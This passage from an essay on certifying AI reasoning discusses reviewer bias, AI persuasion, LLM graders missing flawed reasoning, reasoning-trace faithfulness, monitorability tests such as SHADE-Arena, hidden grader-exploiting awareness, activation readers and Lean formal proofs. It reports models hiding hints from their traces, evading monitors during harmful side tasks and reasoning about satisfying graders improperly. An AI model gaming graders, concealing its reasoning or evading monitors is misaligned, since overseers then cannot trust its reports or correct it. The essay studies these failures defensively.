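3. A new group answered on their own, then did 300 trials in which they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own.

Before seeing any of the program's answers, the new group said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the 300 trials, they answered each set once before seeing the program's answer to it, and the share of these first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. The program had learned a slight bias from people, and its answers produced a much larger bias in other people. When humans took the program's place in the same procedure, the bias did not grow.

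The program amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct labels, with enough switched that 53% were "more sad", and its bias stayed at three percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If the labels are only weakly related to the faces, a program does best by always giving the more common answer. If language models learn from reviewers' verdicts in a similar way, a slight bias among reviewers could grow most on the hardest arguments, where their verdicts are least consistent.

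Judging faces at a glance is very different from checking a proof, and people may be easier to sway when they have little to reason about. People's judgements also improved when they worked with an accurate program, so the program's influence isn't always harmful. But that benefit depends on the program being accurate, which is what an evaluator is supposed to find out.

### When the system argues its case

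Reviewers of an AI system's reasoning read an argument as well as an answer, and current models argue very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a stance on British policy, before and after they discussed it by text with an AI system or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

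Much of the models' advantage came from volume. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the models sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

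People could hardly distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is the finding most relevant to certification. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its auditors.

Someone who changes their mind about a policy may have heard good arguments. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether truth helps an argument persuade. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy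 rated the model as more informative. Arguments against a conspiracy did produce more of the large changes of mind. But if weak cases persuade about as often as strong ones, a reviewer's being persuaded has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it is almost no evidence that the case is strong.

#### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

Other recent work suggests that AI persuasion is much weaker in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 21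 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered a covert argument, despite efforts to steer conversations towards economics. Those who did usually got a passing mention, and the median conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open group. This limited exposure makes the result compatible with that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who had paid people to sit through the whole conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world.

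Reviewing is more like the study setting than like everyday use, because reviewers have to read the system's argument. The covert result is more reassuring about evaluators who only use a chatbot for other things, since stray remarks probably won't change their views much. It is less reassuring if they use the chatbot hundreds of times for the same kind of judgement they will later have to make alone, as the people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment did.

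Velez and colleagues also ran a small test using an openly available model that predicts which replies users will prefer. It scored covertly persuasive replies well above openly persuasive ones to the same messages. Training on users' preferences might therefore discourage open persuasion but not covert persuasion. The covert replies had little effect in this study, but people who received them rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

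### What people have that models lack

Defenders of human review can reply that people know things that text can't supply. If a system proposes that one person carry a wardrobe down a spiral staircase, anyone who has moved house will object, however good the argument looks on paper. People also have different histories, while many models were trained on much the same text. And unlike a model, an engineer can lose her licence for signing off an unsafe bridge, which gives her a reason to check again.

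Glickman and Sharot's experiment gives some support to the point about experience. When people learned from the same slightly biased answers as the program, they said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, far less than the program did. The researchers suggest that people draw on earlier experience and expectations as well as what they have just seen. The evidence on accountability is weaker. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference, but the bonus was 75 pence, which is very different from the risk of losing a licence.

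But reviewers whose different history leads them to make different mistakes from the system may still miss the system's mistakes. Reviewers learn where to look from errors they have met before, so they may not think to check for a mistake they would never make themselves. In the examples that Wen and colleagues examined, the original model often defended one answer and ended with the other, which reviewers caught easily. After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler.

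A human reviewer can therefore be independent of the system but bad at finding errors, or the reverse. Suppose a reviewer misses 60% of the system's flawed arguments, for reasons unrelated to the system. She would approve 120 of the 200 flawed arguments, twice as many as an LLM judge that shares the system's weaknesses and misses 30%. She would be worse than the judge as the only check, but still valuable as a second one, because if her misses are unrelated to the judge's, only 36 flawed arguments would get past both.

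### Keeping a judgement independent

The most direct precaution is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's. This worked very well for Zhou's LLM judge. In Glickman and Sharot's study, people changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the program disagreed, so recording the first answer preserves a judgement that would otherwise be lost. But the first answers themselves became more biased as the trials went on, which recording them doesn't prevent.

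Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer therefore protects it from that answer, but not from the influence of AI answers in earlier cases. Bringing in fresh reviewers should help, since first answers were still close to unbiased in the first block. It should also help to give regular reviewers occasional batches without AI answers and compare their verdicts with those they gave before they began working with the AI. Glickman and Sharot tested neither remedy, and neither experiment involved people judging long arguments.

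For the same reason, reviewers on a panel should work without seeing the same suggestion if their agreement is to count as evidence. Where suggestions save too much time to give up, a random sample of cases reviewed without them would show how much of the agreement depends on the suggestions.

Reviewers can also limit what the system sends them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, holding a model to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, but it was still as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater. A strict word limit could also remove steps that a reviewer needs to check. Time away from the argument may help too. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few certificates can be delayed that long, and the follow-up doesn't show how much the effect would have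 faded in a week.

Other measures have weaker or mixed support:

- **Choosing sceptical reviewers.** In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.
- **Making reviewers supply the right answer.** When people had to enter a corrected figure, they flagged fewer suggestions. Overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. For a certificate this is a poor trade, since they missed more errors.
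- **Correcting reviewers afterwards.** Later corrections reversed the effect of the pro-conspiracy conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiments. This requires someone who already knows which claims were false.
- **Telling the system to be accurate.** An instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for conspiracies. It is little help in certification, where the system's reliability is still in question.

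Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the system's can use it to check the system's conclusion, but not its reasoning. When a problem is too hard for them to solve, they have no answer to record and may have to rely mostly on the system's own argument.

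## Does reading the reasoning add an independent check?

Reviewers who cannot solve a problem themselves can still check the system's reasoning trace line by line. What they gain from this depends on whether the trace is valid and how faithful it is. A trace is valid if each step follows from the premises and earlier steps, and faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer.

A trace can be valid or faithful without being both. Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime and adds that her teacher says it isn't. The model writes, "91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime." The argument is valid, but if the model would have agreed with the teacher about any number, the trace is unfaithful because it leaves out what produced the answer. Another model, asked the same question without the teacher's opinion, writes, "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." If that is how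 it reached its answer, the trace is faithful but the argument is invalid.

To certify a single argument, an evaluator only needs to check that it is valid, because 7 × 13 is 91 whatever led the model to write it. Faithfulness matters when certifying a system, because the evaluator then uses the trace to predict how the system will handle the next question. A model that follows the teacher will be wrong when the teacher is wrong, and an evaluator can't tell this from the model's valid argument about 91.

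### Finding the faulty step

A reviewer may be able to check every step of an argument that she could never have devised. Her verdict also need not depend on what she thinks of the conclusion. If she checked perfectly, she would reject an invalid argument even for a conclusion that she and the system both wrongly believe. (A mechanical proof checker works this way on arguments in a formal language.)

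Steps in ordinary language leave more room for judgement, and small error rates add up over a long argument. If its errors are independent, a checker that wrongly objects to one sound step in a hundred would reject about 26% of sound thirty-step arguments, or 208 of the 800 sound arguments in the batch of 1,000. The checker could reject fewer sound arguments by letting doubtful steps pass, but it would then miss more flaws.

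Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of long solutions in which experts had identified the errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the error. A Claude model judged whether their descriptions matched the experts'. These are the shares of errors that the best model and the human experts named correctly:

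| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Sentences about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments that wrongly judge a program | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that rightly judge a program for the wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The low human score in the top row comes from a single clinician, whereas several clinicians established the right answers. The bottom two rows matter more for certification. Both concern arguments about whether a computer program works. Errors were much harder to find when the argument reached the right verdict. Some of that difficulty may come from ambiguity, since the experts often disagreed about what the error was. But Recchia and colleagues also reviewed common failures and saw that both models and people tended to miss subtle errors in arguments for the right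 conclusion.

Models seem to find errors more reliably when they have a correct solution for comparison. On graduate-level science questions, the best model found the first error in 69.1% of flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3 found it in 78.5% when it also had a correct solution. An evaluator that compares an argument with its own solution benefits in this way only if its own solution is right.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

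Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models can judge reasoning when the answer gives nothing away. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer. They did this in four ways:

- They removed a premise from the problem, so that the solution relied on a fact nobody had supplied.
- They shuffled the steps.
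- They deleted an essential step.
- They had a language model replace the derivation with circular or empty assertions.

This gave 1,001 flawed solutions, which the researchers checked by hand. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, marked each solution from 0 to 3. They received six marked examples and instructions to judge the reasoning strictly. A model counted as catching a flaw if it gave the solution less than full marks. The models also solved the original problems, marked sound solutions, and marked flawed solutions with wrong answers. For comparison, 195 American adults did all four tasks on a set of easier problems.

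| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Passing a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Catching a flaw when the answer is wrong | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Catching a flaw when the answer is right | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

No model missed more than 2.6% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but for flawed solutions with right answers, the miss rate ranged from 16.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 74.8% for o1. People did only about six points worse at catching these flaws than at solving problems.

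Some of the missed flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so the stops are 25 miles apart. It leaves out the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks, reasoning that the student must have done the subtraction without writing it down. Many teachers would do the same, and the people in the study were close to chance on deleted steps. The models were much better at spotting circular arguments. But the models were instructed to penalise logical leaps, and shuffled steps lost marks in one of the marked examples, so a lenient grader was not following its instructions.

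#### How the graders reached their verdicts

Sun and colleagues suspected that the graders often solved the problem themselves and then looked for the same answer in the solution. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the graders' reasoning traces, and it labeled a substantial share as fitting this pattern. Some graders then overlooked the flaw, while others noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. This is fairly weak evidence, because Haiku's labels matched human labels only about three times in four, and a grader's trace may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

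The researchers therefore examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, in four openly available models. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from a grader's activations whether the solution it had just read was valid. For one model, GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right up to 89% of the time on solutions the grader had judged correctly, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions the grader had approved. It stayed near chance even when its training included such cases. The graders therefore seem not to have recognised these flaws internally, at least in a form that a simple probe can detect.

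Another experiment tested whether the right answer caused the approvals. The researchers took flawed solutions that a grader had approved and made copies in which the final answer was one too high. They recorded the grader's activations at the answer in the altered copy, then inserted them while the grader read the original. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The reasoning was equally bad in both versions, so a grader that had checked it properly would have rejected both.

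Process reward models, which developers train specifically to check steps, have a similar weakness. They score each step, and the researchers rejected a solution if any score fell below a threshold. One such model rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly to blame. To label a step cheaply, developers often have a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap in the reasoning and still reach that answer, so the faulty step receives a good score.

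#### How the shared error returns

A grader that works this way compares only conclusions, even though it has the whole argument in front of it. By Mahran's reasoning about perception, a grader that takes in only the answer must give the same verdict to good and bad arguments for that answer. When the grader and the system share a false belief, the grader will approve the system's bad argument for it. An independent check of the steps would be most useful in these cases.

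In the earlier example, all 200 flawed arguments ended in wrong answers, and the judge, which solved each problem itself, approved 60 of them. Suppose instead that 80 of the 200 reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that the judge solves those 80 problems correctly. It would approve all 80 and, at the same rates as before, 36 of the other 120. Its miss rate would rise from 30% to 58%.

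Having the judge commit to its own answer first, as Zhou did, does not expose bad reasoning behind a right answer. Hiding the system's final answer might help a little, though a strong model would usually work out the answer anyway. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. Sun and colleagues think some developers may already have found ways to do this. Testing an evaluator on damaged solutions like theirs can at least show whether it checks the steps.

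### Does the trace report what produced the answer?

Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by giving the model a multiple-choice question with a clue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model picks that answer because of the clue, a faithful trace should mention the clue.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 openly available reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. It examines 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. These models often explain their answer to the user in text that is separate from the reasoning trace. The trace and the answer text treated the hint differently in 55.4% of the cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

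*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its answers. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no sign that a hint was involved. Evaluators therefore need access to the traces themselves, which some companies replace with summaries.

Measuring faithfulness requires judgement. *Lie to Me* scored 69.7% of its cases as faithful using an LLM judge, and 82.6% using keyword matching combined with another model. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A model can also mention a hint without revealing that it relied on it, and it may sometimes have picked the hinted answer for unrelated reasons. Under both methods, traces are often faithful and often not, but neither method gives a failure rate precise enough for a certificate.

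#### When the reasoning has to be written down

A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its trace. But in a long calculation, the model may need to write down intermediate results to use them. Monitorability is how well a reader can follow what a model is doing from its trace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports several measures of it.

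One test uses mathematics and physics questions that have only a few known routes to the answer. When the model answers correctly, an LLM judge checks whether the reasoning trace contains one of those routes. Opus 4.8 wrote down a known route about as often as other recent Claude models, and more often when it reasoned for longer.

Anthropic also looked for information hidden in a trace's wording. It retrained the underlying base model on about 9,000 mathematics traces, either in their original wording or paraphrased by another model. The two resulting models scored about the same on mathematics problems. If the original wording had contained a useful code, paraphrasing should have destroyed it and lowered the score.

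Another test measures how well a model can control what it writes in its trace, for example by avoiding a word when told to. Opus 4.8 was among the worst of the Claude models at this. Anthropic takes this as a modestly good sign, since a model that can't control its trace will find it harder to hide something there deliberately. But the result doesn't rule out reasoning that never appears in the trace.

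SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing, shows the practical value of a trace most clearly. Opus 4.8 succeeded just over 1% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 12% when it could reason in private. Opus 4.8 had been told that the monitor could see its reasoning, yet at maximum effort it mentioned the side task in about 93% of its runs. Claude Mythos Preview did so in about 21%. A monitor that works well on one model's traces could therefore miss much more in another's, even when both models come from the same company.

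Training could also make traces less informative. If developers reward traces that look harmless to a monitor, the traces may change while the model's behavior stays the same, just as training on a reviewer's approval can hide flaws from that reviewer. Anthropic ran several of these tests because technical errors had exposed traces to this kind of supervision in about one in a thousand of Opus 4.8's training episodes.

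### Thoughts about graders

During training, a grader, which is a program or another model, scores a model's work. A model that works out what the grader checks can satisfy those checks without doing the task properly. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 was adding a post to a scheduling tool when it listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning about a grader in the final model.

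That could mean that the model stopped thinking about graders or that it stopped writing about them. The system card has figures from the text and from the activations:

| Where Anthropic looked | What it counted | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | Speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task | About 0.1% |
| Activations | Awareness of a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's output | About 5% |
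| Activations | Awareness that seemed aimed at exploiting the grader | 0.5% |

Awareness of a grader is much broader than planning to satisfy it improperly, and is often harmless, so the figures don't show that the text revealed only one-fiftieth of what was going on. The 0.1% and the 0.5% are closer in meaning, but the 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading. The figures also come from different samples and methods. Anthropic does not consider its activation figures precise, but takes them as a sign that reading traces may not be enough to detect this kind of reasoning.

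Hidden awareness of being graded may be more common in a later model. According to a blog post by Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports it in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments prone to grader-hacking. About 6% were exploitative. Those environments were especially likely to produce such behaviour, so the figures don't show that Fable 5 thinks about graders five times as often as Opus 4.8.

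### Can a model read another model's activations independently?

Anthropic got its activation figures from a natural language autoencoder, a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Both models begin as copies of the model they will examine (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). For Opus 4.8, another Claude-based program then classified the descriptions by whether they showed awareness of a grader.

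The tool and the system therefore have a common origin, but the describing model is rewarded for how closely two lists of numbers match, so it has no direct incentive to flatter the system or reassure an auditor. It does make things up, though. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, although claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about what the system was thinking are much harder to check.

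Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that a description can appear to be based on a model's activations when it isn't. They tested two older tools on small models, with questions such as which currency a country uses. The better tool, working from Llama 3's activations, answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, but Llama 3 did just as well when it read the text. In another experiment, the describing model had learned facts that the examined model hadn't, and it tended to supply those facts instead of reporting that the examined model lacked them. A description based on activations is even harder to distinguish from a good guess when the describing model is a copy of the examined model, because both have learned the same things.

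#### Evidence from outside the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check their readings without relying on the model that wrote the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that Claude had classified the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for, and found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

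In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while hidden instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the model's choice.

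These checks support particular readings, but they don't establish how often the tool raises false alarms. To test whether a model suspects it is being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any description showed suspicion. Anthropic also sampled 50 points per episode for Opus 4.8. If it used the same rule, and one description in a thousand wrongly suggested awareness of a grader, false alarms alone would flag about 5% of episodes. The true figure could also be higher than 5%, since 50 points are a small part of a long episode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such readings to compare tests, not as absolute rates.

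#### Errors that leave no trace inside

Activation readers are most useful when a model represents something internally that it leaves out of its text. Anthropic found such a case when Opus 4.8 described an image that nobody had attached. The model never mentioned the problem in its reasoning, but an internal pattern was active that researchers associate with missing attachments. An evaluator who saw that pattern would have had reason to reject the description, however convincing it was.

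A sincere mistake may leave no discrepancy between a system's trace and its activations. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a probe could not distinguish a grader's activations for flaws it had missed from its activations for valid reasoning. If a system under test likewise mistakes a bad step for a good one, its trace can report its reasoning faithfully and its activations can agree with the trace. Even reading both perfectly would then show only that the system believes its argument, not that the argument is valid.

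## Which checks do not rest on the shared judgement?

When a system and its evaluator tend to make the same mistake, catching it takes an anchor, a check whose result does not come from the judgement they share. The clearest example is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. Running a program, waiting for a predicted event or doing an experiment can also be an anchor, though people have to choose the test and interpret the result.

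### How a proof checker works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean checks a proof roughly as follows:

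1. A person or a model writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof. The proof can use theorems from a library and call on small programs that search for the next step.
2. Lean expands the proof into a proof object, a complete record of which rule each step uses and what the rule applies to.
3. A small program called the kernel works through the proof object, computes what it proves, and compares the result with the statement. If a step breaks a rule or the result doesn't match, the kernel rejects the proof.

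*Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that every step of a formal proof has to go back to definitions, earlier theorems and finally axioms. Other programs can check the same proof object.

An old fallacy shows what this achieves. Let a and b be equal numbers. Then:

a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

a + b = b

If both numbers are 1, the last line reads 2 = 1. The final step cancels a − b, which is zero, although each line looks like ordinary school algebra. In Lean, the rule for cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists here, so the argument fails at that line, regardless of how many readers would have accepted it.

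The check is also equally strict no matter who wrote the proof, even if a model wrote it with help from a closely related model.

Until recently, formal proof was too slow to be much use for certifying AI systems. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

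### Proving the wrong statement

People who rely on such a proof still have to trust that the kernel has no bug that lets a false proof through, that the axioms don't contradict one another, and that the formal statement means what they think it means. In practice, the last of these causes the most trouble.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

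```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n > 2) (h₂ : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → n = p + q
```

In words, for every even n above 2 there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, n is their sum. This is easy to prove by choosing 4 for both p and q. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition "if both are prime" is false, so the statement holds for every n. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, because the statement is true. But the author meant that p and q are prime *and* add up to n, which requires the symbol for "and" (∧) instead of the arrow.

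Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of an error in the other direction. Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But the code uses natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, so nobody can prove it, and someone who tries will probably discover the mistake.

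A mistake that makes a theorem too easy gives no such warning. It is especially likely to survive if the same model writes both the statement and the proof, and its developers or users keep whatever the kernel accepts. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a proof into Lean could easily change its meaning to get the translation accepted. This is the same selection problem, but the weak point is the statement rather than the evaluator. The obvious precaution is to have someone else write the statement before the model begins the proof.

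Extra kernels don't catch altered definitions. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven tiny Lean files, five of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. All seven built without an error message. Three of the false ones relied on altered definitions or types and passed a second, separately written kernel. Only reading the statement and its definitions exposed them. Automated checks caught the other false ones. Two of those used an extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean lists on request. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives the placeholder command as "sorry" and notes that a proof normally needs only three standard axioms.

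Reading the statement takes judgement, so a shared error can still get in here. A reader who confuses the arrow with "and", as the model did, will approve the misstated Goldbach conjecture. But the reader has to check only the statement, which for Fermat's Last Theorem is a line or two, and not the 13 million lines of proof.

### What happened in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena's post confirms that the three withdrawn ones did not.

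The withdrawals fit the idea that a formal check catches errors that get past a model and its developers, but they are weak evidence for it, because there was really only one error, and a random error would have had a 55% chance of landing among the papers without code. The better reason to expect fewer errors in formal proofs is that the kernel would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its release notes, writing that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

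Lean code does not always prove a paper's main result, however. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who assumed the code proved the main result would have been wrong in these cases, and could have found out by reading the theorem stated in the code.

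#### A checked theorem and an unchecked argument

The code can also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the one in the paper. Cole reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (2026) that a group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich found such inconsistencies in work by OpenAI, the company Axiom Math and others. Bastounis and colleagues found one in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one written in English.

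According to Cole, de Moura considers a misstated problem serious but is less concerned about a mismatch in the argument if the result still stands. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true. The mismatch matters more to someone certifying how a system reasons, because if the kernel has checked a different argument, the one in the paper may still be flawed.

Suppose again that, in the batch of 1,000 arguments, 80 of the 200 flawed ones reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A model now writes a Lean proof of every true conclusion by whatever route it can find, and someone confirms that all the statements are right. The 120 flawed arguments with wrong answers fail, because no proof of their conclusions exists. The other 80 pass along with the 800 sound ones. Everything that passes has a true conclusion, but the procedure misses 40% of the flawed arguments.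 To catch those 80, the Lean proof would have to follow the system's own steps.

Translating mathematical prose faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is harder in general than the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no program can translate every text correctly. A mathematician could still check the translation of one particular paper, but there may not be enough mathematicians to check hundreds.

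HumanLean, a tool built by Vechev's group, produces formal proofs that people can read and compare with the paper. Human reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers the group tried. This is encouraging but doesn't establish a low error rate, because even if one translation in four had a mismatch, there would be about a 7.5% chance of seeing none in nine.

#### Errors in human proofs

Formal checking has also exposed mistakes in human mathematics. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, much as primes are for whole numbers. The proof that the known list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, which took 24 days and 43.1 million lines of code.

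Most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 more noteworthy ones, about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it by an alternative route. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. A mistake like this is hard for people to find because a true theorem has no counterexamples that would prompt them to recheck the proof.

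The statement of the classification is also hard to check by reading. Its formal version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of rare and complicated groups, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. The proof is therefore good evidence against most mistakes, but not against a definition that is too broad, because a list with a catch-all entry would be easy to prove complete.

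#### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject the whole approach. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, generalise and use it. DeMillo and Lipton see OpenAI's release as pollution that will exhaust limited human attention, and they object to automated proof on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

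The specification objection, that the formal statement may be the wrong one, is sound, as the 38 theorems show. The regress objection is that the checker itself needs checking. The critics also object that a proof nobody understands adds little to mathematics. That may be true, but someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can do without understanding why. The Unbalanced Group Theorem also weakens the critics' case, because its published proof had been through the social process and was still wrong.

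### Can a formal system prove itself sound?

The regress has a mathematical form in Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem applies to formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Soundness is a stronger property, since a sound system proves only truths. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove little about its own soundness. Let T be a system of the kind Gödel described and P any statement. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. So T can prove that it is sound about P only when it can prove P itself.

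Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can infer that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, adding "not P" to it cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged system can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "not P" contradicts the axioms of T, which means that T proves P.

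A consistent system strong enough for most mathematics therefore cannot prove its own soundness, which is a claim about everything the system could prove. An ordinary proof check does not depend on a soundness proof. To check a proof about whole numbers, the kernel only has to confirm that its particular steps obey the rules, which is a finite calculation like checking a long multiplication.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be of little use, because an inconsistent system of the usual kind proves every statement, including "this system is consistent". Similarly, Reid's man says he is honest whether he is or not.

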